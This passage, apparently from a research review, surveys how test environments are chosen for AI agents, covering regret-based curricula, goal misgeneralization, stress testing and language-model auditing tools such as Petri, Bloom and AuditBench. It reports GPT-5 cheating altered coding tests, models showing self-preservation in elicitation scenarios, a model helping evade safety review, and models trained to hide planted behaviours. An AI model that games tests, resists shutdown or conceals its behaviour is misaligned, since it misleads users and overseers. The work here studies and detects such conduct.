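where p is the agent's success rate. The first factor is the chance that the agent experiences a success it can learn from, and the second is how much it could still improve. The score peaks at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. The method regularly runs the agent in thousands of random levels and trains it on those with the highest scores. The levels it selected had an average learnability of 0.22, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 for those stored by the older methods.

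To see how robust the agents were, Rutherford and colleagues generated 10,000 random solvable levels and ran each agent ten times in every one. They then reran each agent in the levels where it had done worst. The second set of runs matters because an agent can do badly in a level by chance, so the first results would exaggerate the failures. With the laser-guided robot, all the methods had similar average success, but the learnability method did better in the worst levels. This procedure would also suit a tester who can do the 100,000 runs per agent that the first stage requires.

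The experiment also included 1 − p, a score close to true regret, applied only to levels known to be solvable. It matched the learnability method, which suggests that the problem is the estimates, not regret itself. When impossible levels were allowed, the same score did poorly because it favoured them.

Mead and colleagues developed a better estimate, based on drops in the agent's predictions. Suppose the agent predicts a return of 0.8 at some point in a run, but later predicts only 0.2. If the environment is deterministic and the first prediction was right, a better choice after that point could have earned 0.8, so the agent has lost about 0.6. Their score, *maximised negative advantage*, averages these losses over the run.

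They tested it in mazes where a locked door may block the way to the goal. In most random mazes, the agent can ignore the door and the key, but all the test mazes required the key. The table shows the average percentage solved.

| Score used to choose levels | Level replay | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|
| Positive value loss | 3 | 45 |
| MaxMC | 29 | 72 |
| Maximised negative advantage | 84 | 90 |

Agents trained on random levels solved 52%, more than agents trained using level replay with either of the older scores. The learnability method solved 68%. But in Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, ACCEL did better with MaxMC than with the new score.

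Mead and colleagues also made a learned adversary more effective. Theirs fills in each part of the level just before the agent sees it, instead of building the whole level first, which makes it easier to tell which choices caused regret. Agents trained this way on mazes of 21 by 21 squares solved 80% of the test mazes, compared with 43% for level replay and 31% for ACCEL, all using the new score. The method took about four times as much computing time.

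None of these practical scores can support a worst-case bound. Learnability is zero for a level that the agent always fails, and Mead and colleagues also set their score to zero there because the level might be impossible. This suits training, since an agent learns little from a level it never solves. But a tester needs to find the solvable levels that the agent always fails, and both scores rank those last.

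### Levels written as code

The adversaries described so far could only adjust parameters that someone had listed in advance. Language models can write new levels as programs, including new rules and goals.

Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *COvolve*, had GPT-5.2 write both the levels and the policies as Python programs:

1. The model writes several variants of the latest policy, and the system keeps the one that does best in the latest level.
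2. The system runs every stored policy 100 times in every stored level and records the results in a table.
3. From the table, it calculates the mix of policies with the highest worst-case result across the stored levels.
4. The model writes several variants of the latest level, and the system keeps the one where this mix does worst.

Mixing two policies can give a better worst case than using either alone. Suppose one policy succeeds 100% of the time in level A and 20% in level B, while another succeeds 40% of the time in A and 80% in B. Their worst cases are 20% and 40%, but using the first policy in a third of runs and the second in the rest gives 60% success in both levels.

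In driving, maze and navigation tasks, COvolve produced increasingly complex levels, and Sygkounas and colleagues found that the mix was essential to keep the agent able to solve earlier ones. Because the table is finite, the earlier result about numbers of levels applies, so with ten stored policies the hardest mix needs at most ten levels. However, that mix is the hardest only for those ten policies and the levels written so far. COvolve also minimises return instead of maximising regret, so it needs hand-written checks to reject impossible mazes.

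*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) describes using a language model to train an agent for Craftax, a long survival and combat game. The model can change the terrain, the agent's starting equipment, the combat rules and the goal. The system looks for a level that the agent solves at least half the time but whose existing variants the agent solves less than a quarter of the time, favouring levels with high learnability. The model then writes a new variant of that level, using the agent's recent results.

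Mitsides and colleagues had to add a large bonus for completing each level's goal. Without it, agents collected the game's easy rewards and ignored the goal, so the system couldn't distinguish a level that was too hard from one the agent wasn't trying to solve. With the bonus, the method's average return in Craftax was 17% higher than the best earlier method's. Its agents also won some of the late-game fights, which agents trained by the earlier methods had never won.

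## Finding environments that separate the intended goal from a similar one

An agent can do well in every level it trains on and still have learned the wrong goal. The mistake is visible only in levels where the wrong goal and the intended one require different behaviour. Choosing levels by regret should help find these, because an agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal in them earns much less reward than it could.

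### The cheese and the corner

Abdel Sadek and colleagues illustrate the problem with a mouse that learns to find cheese in a maze. In nearly all the training mazes, the cheese is in the top left corner. A mouse that has learned to go to that corner does as well in those mazes as one that has learned to go to the cheese. If someone then puts the cheese elsewhere, the first mouse still navigates skilfully to the top left corner and misses the cheese.

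This failure is called *goal misgeneralization*. The agent remains capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. "Go to the corner" is a *proxy goal*, which calls for the same behaviour as the intended goal in most training levels but not in all levels. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which an agent learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

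Testing the mouse in more mazes with the cheese in the corner would not show whether it has learned to seek the cheese or the corner. Suppose a tester thinks the two goals are equally likely, and a mouse with either goal would solve 98% of such mazes. Each success is then equally likely under both goals, so after 1,000 successes the tester should still think the goals equally likely. This is true however much the mazes differ in their walls and starting points.

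Now suppose the tester moves the cheese to the opposite side of one maze. A cheese-seeking mouse would reach it 98% of the time, and a corner-seeking mouse might reach it by chance 2% of the time. With these invented numbers, one success raises the probability that the mouse has the intended goal from 50% to 98%.

In a *distinguishing level* like this one, pursuing the proxy goal gives a poor result by the intended goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level *C-distinguishing* if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal earns a return on the intended goal more than C below the best possible. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended one. Moving the cheese doesn't always produce a useful test. If the cheese lies on the way to the corner, a corner-seeking mouse will collect it, and if walls surround the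 cheese, no mouse can reach it.

### Two theorems

Suppose returns run from 0 to 1. Let α be the share of C-distinguishing levels in training and β their share in deployment, with all other levels non-distinguishing. Training is rarely perfect, so suppose it may end with any policy whose value on the training objective is within a tolerance ε of the best possible.

The first theorem is about training that maximises average return over randomly drawn levels. If α is no larger than ε, this objective permits a policy that, in deployment, pursues the proxy goal perfectly and falls more than β·C short of the best average return.

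The second theorem is about training that minimises maximum regret. If a policy's maximum regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its average return in deployment is at most ε below the best average return, whatever the values of α and β.

If 1% of training levels are distinguishing and the tolerance is 0.02, random training may end with a policy that always pursues the proxy goal. This policy earns the best possible return in the other 99% of training levels and loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most 0.01, which is within the tolerance. If all deployment levels are distinguishing and C is 0.8, the same policy can lose more than 0.8 in every deployment level.

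Minimax-regret training with the same tolerance excludes the proxy-seeking policy, because the adversary could always choose distinguishing levels, where that policy's regret is above 0.8. The agent in this theorem sees the whole level, so a single policy could act optimally on every level, and the lowest possible maximum regret is 0. Any policy that meets the tolerance therefore has an average regret of at most 0.02 on every mix of levels, including the deployment mix. If the best possible return in deployment is 0.95, the proxy-seeking policy's return could be below 0.15, while the minimax-regret policy's return must be at least 0.93.

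The first theorem shows only that random training can accept a bad policy, not that it will produce one. Raising the share of distinguishing levels to 2.5% would exclude any policy that loses more than 0.8 in each of them, because its average training loss would exceed 0.02. But training could still accept a policy that failed in only half of them.

Random testing can also miss the levels that distinguish the intended goal from the similar one. If 1% of levels do so, 100 random draws will include none of them 37% of the time, and a corner-seeking mouse could then pass every test.

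The minimax-regret guarantee is also weaker under more realistic conditions. If the adversary only finds levels whose regret is within η of the highest, the limit on the loss becomes ε + η. If the agent can't see everything that matters about a level, some regret may be unavoidable, as in the T-shaped mazes of the previous section. Suppose the best policy still has a maximum regret of 0.5, but deployment contains only levels where zero regret is possible. The limit in the example then rises from 0.02 to 0.52.

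### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas in mazes of 13 by 13 squares. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, then tested the agents in levels that were nearly all distinguishing. In two of the three worlds the agent had to reach the cheese, and in the third it had to open chests, using up one key for each.

| World | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels | Share that random training needed |
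|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the top left corner | The cheese is elsewhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the dish | The cheese and dish are apart | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Collect keys as well as chests | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 keys and 10 chests | About 10% |

Below these shares, agents trained on random levels still did well in ordinary levels, but in distinguishing levels they went to the corner or the dish, or collected far more keys than they could use. Longer training helped a little. In Cheese on a Dish, it eventually fixed the problem when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing. For smaller shares, 1.5 billion steps of training on random levels helped less than 200 million steps with most regret-based methods.

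The goal the agents learned also depended on how their input encoded the maze. In Cheese on a Dish, the input repeated the dish's position six times and gave the cheese's position once. When both appeared once, random training was fairly robust even with few distinguishing levels. A tester who looked only at the mazes would not have known that the input repeated the dish's position.

The regret-based methods were level replay, which stores high-regret levels and trains on them again, and ACCEL, which also edits the stored levels. In Cheese in the Corner, all versions learned the intended goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did so with fewer. ACCEL with exact regret did well in all three worlds at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels, including 1 in 100,000. Its edits in these experiments never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so it had to find a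 rare example and make variations of it. When edits could move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests, ACCEL could prevent the failure even if the generator produced no distinguishing levels.

The team could calculate exact regret only because they could compute the best possible return in these small mazes. The practical alternative was to subtract the agent's current average return in a level from the highest return it had ever earned there. In Keys and Chests, this estimate made ACCEL do worse than random training. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so an agent is unlikely to earn a high return there by luck. If it has never opened more than one of the three chests and now usually opens one, its estimated regret is about zero, although it could earn much more. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think ACCEL's flexibility made matters worse, because it used the misleading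 estimates to guide its edits.

They also tested some of the Cheese in the Corner agents with the cheese in 122 different squares, keeping the walls and the mouse's starting point fixed. Better training methods generally produced agents that could reach the cheese in more squares, but some agents had blind spots at particular positions. One success with the cheese away from the corner is therefore good evidence against a pure "go to the corner" rule, but it doesn't prove that the agent will seek the cheese wherever it is placed.

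### What the method needs

Minimax-regret training can work without anyone knowing the proxy goal in advance, but it needs two things. The first is the ability to generate levels that distinguish the proxy goal from the intended one. For example, if the test system for an email assistant only has addresses inside the company, no adversary can create a meeting with an outsider.

The second is a reward that is correct in those levels. Suppose the score for the meeting task checks only whether every attendee received a full summary. An agent that sends the outside firm the reminder about the lawsuit then gets full marks and has zero regret, while one that leaves the reminder out loses marks. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in such unusual cases. A faulty score in a distinguishing level also undermines tests, because it can make the wrong goal look like the right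 one.

### Changing one feature at a time

A tester who suspects a particular proxy can check for it by changing only the suspected feature. Déletang and colleagues did this with an agent that had to find a pill at one end of a T-shaped maze. In training, the floor type (sand or grass) always matched the side the pill was on. They compared this agent with one trained on every combination of floor and side.

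In mazes with the usual pairing of floor and pill side, both agents found the pill about 99% of the time. When the team chose the pill's side independently of the floor, the second agent still found it in 99.6% of runs, but the first found it in only about half. The first agent was following the floor, which still matched the pill half the time by chance. When the team changed only the floor, the first agent changed its choice but the second did not.

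In the square room described earlier, a narrow test set could hide this kind of difference. When both agents were tested with rewards only in the south, the one trained under that condition succeeded 96.5% of the time and the one trained with rewards anywhere in the room succeeded 98.8% of the time, so a tester could easily have approved both.

Even in the right level, agents with different goals sometimes get similar scores. In another of Déletang and colleagues' experiments, a reward lay behind a door that was sometimes closed, and the agent needed a key to open it. An agent trained only with closed doors picked up the key 99.6% of the time even when the door was open. An agent trained with both open and closed doors did so about half the time. Both collected the reward in at least 97% of runs, so to tell them apart, the tester had to record whether they picked up the key.

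*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a similar tendency in a language-model agent. The agent always succeeded when it needed a key to reach its goal, but objects that resembled goals also affected its behaviour, even though they were useless and carried no reward. One suggested explanation is that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

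The hard part of these experiments is thinking of the right feature to change. Déletang and colleagues could see that the floor matched the pill, but they don't expect the cause to be so visible in general, and they were unsure how to automate the search. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used a language model to automate much of it. The model looks for unexpected behaviour in another model's answers to a large collection of prompts, then runs 5 to 15 experiments on each case. In each experiment, it edits the prompt and compares how often the behaviour occurs.

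In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code that generates random numbers, giving the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigating model renamed the code's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30. Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic. In a more worrying case, a model helped an employee secretly get around safety review and legal oversight, and the investigation traced this to an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold".

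An investigation costs about one or two dollars, so one-feature experiments are practical on a large scale. The measured effect of an edit is more reliable than the explanation based on it. Karvonen and colleagues warn that many of the explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong, and that an edit may change several things at once. Most of their prompts came from ordinary conversations, and only about 9% were records of agents at work.

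### Distinguishing levels for coding agents

Passing automatic tests is an obvious proxy goal for a coding agent whose user wants a program that meets a written specification. The agent can run the tests to check its work. Because a correct program normally passes them, the agent would normally write the same code for either goal.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) separated the two goals by changing tests to conflict with the specification. For example, if the specification implied that a function should return 2, they changed one test to require 3. An agent could then pass only by violating the specification, which it had been told to prioritise. To make sure the score was right on one benchmark, SWE-bench, they removed any altered task that the known correct solution or a solution that changed nothing could pass.

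GPT-5, a 2025 model, passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered test, but only 2.9% of similarly altered tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of simpler, single-file problems. A tester who used only LiveCodeBench would have concluded that the agent nearly always followed the specification. The two sets also used different scaffolds, so the tasks may not explain the whole difference.

Instructions mattered just as much. In a version of LiveCodeBench with directly contradictory tests, changing the instructions reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. The strictest instructions were to stop and report any flawed tests. On the original tasks, the wording made no statistically significant difference to performance, so ordinary tests would not have revealed its effect on cheating. On the contradictory version of SWE-bench, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, but only 9% when it could end the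 task by asking for human help.

### Choosing levels by the hypotheses they separate

A tester can use the same approach to choose a small test set. The tester first lists the rules the agent may have learned, then works out what each rule would make it do in each candidate level. The best levels are those where the rules lead to different behaviour.

In the earlier email assistant example, the recipients in level A were all staff, and level B added one outsider. Suppose the notes in A and B mark the reminder about the lawsuit as internal. Level D is the same as B, except that the reminder has no such mark. The table shows who would receive the reminder under four possible rules.

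| Rule the agent may have learned | Level A | Level B | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep confidential matters from outsiders (intended) | Everyone | Staff only | Staff only |
| Send everyone the full summary | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone |
| Keep only marked items from outsiders | Everyone | Staff only | Everyone |
| Leave all reminders out of summaries | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

Level D alone separates the intended rule from the other three. Levels B and D together identify which of the four rules the agent follows, although the two levels differ by only one small mark. In practice the tester would run each level several times, since the agent may not follow any rule consistently.

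This is a reason to choose levels for what they can reveal about the agent, not just for how different they look. Variety is still useful because the table can only include rules that someone has thought of. Karvonen and colleagues' method combines the two approaches by searching widely for surprising behaviour, then making small edits to find the cause.

Theory supports this way of choosing levels. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) studies how to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. In a single environment, many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, however long the experimenter watches. An experimenter who can design new environments needs only a few to rule out the alternatives, and the number needed grows only logarithmically. If only a fixed list of environments is available, choosing the most informative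 one at each step is close to the best strategy.

*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) proves a stronger result for a tester who only wants to know whether an agent's goal is acceptable. Two specially built environments are enough to verify that the agent's return will be within a chosen amount of the best possible in all of the infinitely many environments with the same states and reward function.

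The result depends on very strong assumptions. The tester must be able to build any environment and see what the agent would do in every state of it. The agent must also be rational, meaning here that it always chooses actions that maximise one fixed reward function. The tester relies on this rationality assumption to extend the results to new environments. Brown and colleagues show that without it, no finite number of observed actions can prove that an agent always acts optimally, even in a single environment. For example, an agent that picks one of four moves at random will pass five checks, each with one right answer, about once in 1,000 attempts.

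GPT-5's results in Zhong and colleagues' experiments don't fit the assumption well. Whatever the wording, an agent whose fixed goal was to meet the specification would have refused to cheat, and one whose fixed goal was to pass the tests would have cheated. A more complicated goal, such as following whatever the instructions emphasise, might explain both results, but the tester would then need more levels to separate that goal from similar ones.

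## Searching for environments in which the agent fails

A tester with no specific hypothesis about what the agent may have learned can use a program to search for levels in which it fails. The program proposes a level, runs the agent in it, scores how close the agent came to failing, and uses the score to propose the next level. The adversaries in regret-based training work similarly, but here the agent's policy stays fixed and the aim is to collect failures.

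The score matters because failures alone give the program little information to guide its search. For the email assistant, the score might be the probability that the model includes the reminder about the lawsuit in its email to the outside firm. The program could then reword the meeting notes repeatedly, keeping each change that raises this probability, long before the agent leaks anything.

Suppose the search finds a level where the agent leaks the reminder, and the agent leaks it again in 20 of 50 further runs. The failure rate on that level is around 40%, so the worst case over the whole environment space is at least about that bad, however the program found the level. The further runs are necessary because a search that ran 1,000 levels once each, all with a 1% failure rate, would produce about ten failures by chance, and those ten levels would be no worse than the rest.

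A search that finds no failures doesn't set an upper limit on how badly the agent can fail. It doesn't even put an upper limit on the average failure rate, because the program didn't draw its levels from real use.

### Aircraft and cars

Engineers use such searches on systems that fail too rarely for random testing. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, tested prototypes of ACAS X, which warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. They looked for simulated encounters in which two aircraft still came within 100 feet of each other vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The program controlled how the pilots flew when they were not following a warning. It learned by trial and reward, and its total reward for a run was

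log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + (R if the aircraft nearly collided, otherwise −d)

where p(xₜ) is how likely the pilots' manoeuvres at step t are under a model of air traffic, R is a fixed bonus, and d is the distance between the aircraft at their closest. At first, the penalty d draws the program towards near misses. Once it has found a near collision, it can raise its reward only by making the manoeuvres more likely. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the program ends up looking for the most likely sequence of events that leads to a near collision. Without this preference for likely events, it could simply have one pilot swerve into the other at the last moment.

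The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 of 100 between three. For the other encounters, Lee and colleagues say it is uncertain whether a near collision was impossible or the search missed one. Random sampling with the same computing time found no near collisions, so we can't calculate how many runs the search saved.

Many of the failures required very unusual flying, such as a pilot at first doing the opposite of what the system advised. A more important failure involved three aircraft, which could all receive conflicting messages and fail to separate because ACAS X coordinated aircraft in pairs. Its developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

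Searching for collisions, mostly in simulators, has also become a typical way to test whole self-driving systems (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022, *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing*). The results depend on what counts as a failure. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019), a program controlled the pedestrians at a simulated crosswalk and the errors in an approaching car's sensors. In two of three scenarios, the program found a collision that was the pedestrian's fault, so the designer learned nothing about how to improve the car. In the other, the car was at fault because it ignored people until they stepped into the road and then had too little time to react.

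Koren and colleagues suggest counting only collisions the car is responsible for, which would require a formal definition of blame. Scoring by regret would help with the same problem, since a collision no driver could have avoided has zero regret.

They compared two search methods with each other, but not with random testing. The method using a neural network needed about a million simulator steps or fewer per scenario, while the older method needed between 1.85 million and 1.6 billion. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, later reduced the steps needed in a realistic, compute-heavy simulator by first finding failures in a cruder one and then adapting them.

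A search can also start from a covering array. In *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2018) tested their tool, Sim-ATAV, on a simulated street with parked cars and a jaywalking pedestrian. The street had 16 parameters, including the colours of the cars and the pedestrian's speed, and a covering array of 47 simulations included all 2,562 pairs of values. Sim-ATAV then used another 153 simulations to adjust the continuous parameters of the most promising cases.

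Collisions were easy to find on this street because the car's controller was simple. Tuncali and colleagues therefore looked for cases on the boundary between safe and unsafe, where the car barely hits something or barely misses it. Over 20 trials, their method came closer to this boundary on average than random testing. Each method had 200 simulations per trial, so the experiment shows that the search gets better results from the same number of simulations, but not how many simulations it would save.

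### How many runs a search can save

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, measured the saving. Some of the agents they tested drove a simulated car and failed if it hit a wall. Others kept a simulated human body standing and failed if it fell. The finished agents failed too rarely for a program to learn much from their failures. The team therefore trained a network to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions, using records from the agents' training, when they were weaker and failed more often. To test a finished agent, the program drew many random starting conditions, ran the agent only in the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeated this until the agent failed.

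The table gives medians over five agents, so the ratios don't exactly match the numbers of runs.

| | Driving | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Expected runs to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Expected runs to find a failure, guided search | 5 | 33 |
| Reduction in runs | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Reduction in time, including training the predictor | 27 times | 61 times |

The standing agents had trained for just under 300,000 runs. With a failure rate of one in 110,000, even a random test of 300,000 runs would have about a 7% chance of finding no failures.

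The team also tried a simpler search, which reran the starting conditions that had caused failures in training. For one of the standing agents, this search found no failures, although the agent still failed from other starting conditions. The agent may have learned to handle the cases it had practised without losing the underlying weakness. The guided search has a similar limitation, because it assumes that the finished agent fails in ways related to its earlier failures.

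### Why the failures found are not a failure rate

In the guided search, the standing agent fell about once in 33 runs, but from random starting conditions it fell once in 110,000. Taking the first figure as the failure rate in use would overestimate that rate by a factor of more than 3,000. Similarly, the 18% figure for ACAS X is not its failure rate in use, because the search program steered the pilots towards each other. The program also found more near collisions when Lee and colleagues gave it more computing time, although ACAS X itself stayed the same.

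Importance sampling, which Angell and colleagues used on single answers, can estimate the failure rate in real use from the results of the search. The tester weights each failure by how common its level is in real use relative to the search. Suppose one kind of level makes up one in 10,000 runs in real use but half the runs in the search, and the agent fails in 20% of its runs on those levels and no others. It then fails in 10% of all runs in the search. Each failure has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimated failure rate in real use is 10% × 0.0002, or 0.002%.

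With this correction, Uesato and colleagues needed far fewer runs to estimate a failure rate to within a factor of three, 95% of the time: 750 instead of 11,000 for driving, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for standing. The correction also helped them choose between agents. When they ran random tests on 50 versions of the standing agent, 36 never failed, so the tests couldn't rank those 36. The weighted search found a version more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

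The weighted estimate is correct on average if the search has some chance of proposing every level where the agent could fail in use. If the search very rarely proposes some of those levels, most estimates will be too low. The tester also has to know how often each level comes up in use and how often the search proposes it. For the email assistant, nobody knows the first frequency, and the second is very hard to work out if a language model invents the levels.

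### Language models as auditors

Language models can nevertheless search a far wider range of situations than a program that adjusts listed parameters. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool with which one model audits another in three stages:

1. *Seed instructions:* A researcher describes in ordinary language what to investigate, such as whether a model will blackmail someone to preserve its goals.
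2. *Auditing loop:* An auditor model plans a scenario and acts out everything around the model under test. It writes the model's standing instructions, sends it messages as the user, and invents tools and their results. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else.
3. *Scoring:* A judge model scores every transcript for qualities such as deception and sycophancy (excessive agreement or praise), so that people can read the most worrying ones.

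Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 models with 111 seeds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score for misaligned behaviour, about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, and GPT-5 scored slightly higher. The highest scores were around 0.44. Anthropic warns that Sonnet 4.5 tended to speculate about whether it was in a test, which makes its score harder to compare. Petri 2.0 adds measures to make the scenarios more realistic.

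The transcripts showed behaviour that would not be visible in an average score. In several, models working for fictional organisations tried to report wrongdoing they found in the files. When Anthropic changed one factor at a time, the models did this less often when their instructions gave them less freedom to act or when the organisation's leaders were not involved in the wrongdoing. But some models tried to report even harmless "wrongdoing", such as putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggests that they may have been following familiar story patterns more than trying to prevent harm.

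Petri looks for many kinds of behaviour in scenarios that people suggest. Bloom, which Anthropic released soon afterwards, measures how often it can elicit a single behaviour. In the *understanding* stage, a model reads the researcher's description of the behaviour and any example transcripts, and works out what to measure. In the *ideation* stage, a model invents scenarios meant to elicit the behaviour, each with a situation, a user and a set of instructions. During *rollout*, another model simulates the user and the tools in each scenario. In the *judgment* stage, a judge scores each transcript, and a further model reviews the whole set.

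Anthropic used Bloom to test 16 models for four behaviours, with 100 scenarios each, and counted a behaviour as present if the judge scored it at least 7 out of 10. For self-preservation, the rate was 87% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 10% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 7% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The scenarios were designed to bring out self-preservation, so these rates are weak evidence of how often it occurs in ordinary use. The rates also changed with settings such as conversation length. But in a study of how much four models favoured themselves when choosing between models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased whatever the settings.

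To check whether Bloom could detect real differences, Anthropic instructed models to show ten quirks and compared them with ordinary models. Bloom separated the two for nine of the quirks. For the tenth, self-promotion, a manual review found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much. Anthropic also compared judge models on 40 transcripts that people had scored. The correlation with the human scores was 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic used as the judge, but only 0.47 for GPT-5.

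What people write at the start largely determines what both tools cover. Anthropic acknowledges that Petri's 111 seeds are too few to explore many unusual cases. If none of them involves sharing notes with outsiders, Petri is unlikely to test whether the email assistant leaks the reminder, however many conversations it holds. Bloom invents new scenarios each time, but they all concern the behaviour described in its seed file. Anthropic therefore asks researchers to cite the seed file when they report Bloom results.

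### Repetition in generated scenarios

Even within one topic, the scenarios a language model generates may vary less than their number suggests. In *The Shadow Self*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) wanted realistic situations in which an agent might misbehave without being asked to. When they used a single detailed prompt to generate whole scenarios, the results usually followed a few patterns. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, did not solve the problem. They observed this but did not measure how much the scenarios repeated.

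They solved this by building each scenario in steps, starting with a motive, such as saving effort, and a risky action, such as disclosing private data. A model then added a role for the agent, a situation, a safe way out, message logs and working tools. In one example, an agent summarises patient records at an overcrowded hospital. It has a tool that would send the records to an outside service, and the staff are pressing it to hurry.

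They then removed scenarios whose backgrounds were too similar, as measured by text embeddings, and those that failed checks for problems such as implausible details or broken tools. Of 2,500 candidates, 1,396 (56%) remained. In a larger set with more kinds of risky action, 8,720 of 20,000 (44%) remained. The share may have fallen because new scenarios increasingly resembled earlier ones, but the figures don't separate scenarios removed for similarity from those removed for other faults.

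The similarity filter compares wording, so it can keep a scenario that repeats the same dilemma in a new setting and remove one that differs in a crucial detail. Any repetition that remains makes the set less informative. If 100 scenarios are split equally among ten patterns, and results within a pattern have a correlation of 0.5, the survey formula that Kaur uses implies that they provide about as much information as 18 independent scenarios.

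### How often an audit finds a planted behaviour

An audit that finds nothing is more reassuring if the same method usually finds problems known to exist. To test auditing methods in this way for *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 kinds of behaviour in copies of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. One copy flattered users, for example, and another subtly favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways and used two methods to train the models not to confess, producing 56 models.

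An investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit succeeded if any guess was right. The team repeated the audit 16 times for each model and each set of tools.

| What the investigator could use | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and a set of Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Chat and batches of prompts that supply the start of the model's answer | 51.6% |
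| Chat and batches of prompts that make the model write as the user | 53.2% |
| Chat and batches of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |

In the three best setups, a helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time. When the investigator had to write these prompts itself, it did no better than with chat alone. This suggests that varied prompts help, but the number of prompts may have mattered as much as their variety. In two thirds of the audits where the investigator could write plain text for the model to continue, it never did so.

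Petri's transcripts helped the investigator find some behaviours but made it worse at finding others. In 41 of 64 audits with the transcripts, it discovered that a model deferred to mistaken users, compared with 17 using chat alone. But it found a strong concern for animal welfare in 37 audits with the transcripts, down from 60. Sheshadri and colleagues explain that Petri's standard seeds cover a fairly narrow set of scenarios, many of them about high-stakes sabotage. Investigators that read the summaries also questioned the models about a third as often, and half of these investigators used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri.

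Success depended heavily on how the team had trained the models. The average success rate across all the tools was 51.3% for the easiest type, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. It was 22.2% for the hardest type, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. On that type, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Behaviours that arise by accident in normal training may be even harder to find, because deliberate training on one narrow behaviour can leave clear traces in a model.

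Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour of this kind. If an audit that would detect it 35.5% of the time finds nothing, the chance only falls to 39%, or to 30% with the best tool in the table. Both figures assume that the tester can recognise a correct finding. In AuditBench, a separate model that knew the answer checked the ten guesses, but in a real audit someone would have to investigate each one.

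Repeating the same audit helps less than it would if the results were independent, because an investigator tends to miss the same behaviours each time. Five independent audits, each with a 35.5% chance of success, would find the behaviour 89% of the time. But for one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator using only chat succeeded in 1 of 16 audits. At that rate, five more would have about a 28% chance of finding the behaviour. When the investigator could use batches of plain text or of opening words for the model's answers, it succeeded in 15 of 16.

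## How well a few benchmark tasks stand in for many

Searches and audits create new levels, but people who run a benchmark usually already have a fixed list of tasks and the results of many earlier agents. They want to know which tasks a new agent can skip. Researchers can measure how well a few tasks stand in for many in this setting because the full results are available for comparison.

### Five Atari games for fifty-seven

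For years, researchers trained and tested game-playing agents separately on each of 57 Atari games and reported the median score. *Atari-5* (Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter, 2022) estimated that repeating this once for a leading agent would cost between $31,000 and $110,000 in rented computing, and looked for a few games whose scores could predict the median.

*Atari-5: Distilling the Arcade Learning Environment down to Five Games* collected published scores for 62 algorithms and put them on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 100. The scores still differed by orders of magnitude between games, so the paper used their logarithms. For the possible sets of five games, it fitted a weighted sum of the five scores to each algorithm's median score across all the games. It kept the set that best predicted the median for algorithms left out of the fit, which was *Battle Zone*, *Double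 Dunk*, *Name This Game*, *Phoenix* and *Q\*bert*.

The typical error in the median was about 10% with these five games, 27% with *Name This Game* alone, and 7% with ten games. Seven games from an influential earlier paper, which were not chosen this way, gave an error of 39%, higher than that from *Name This Game* alone.

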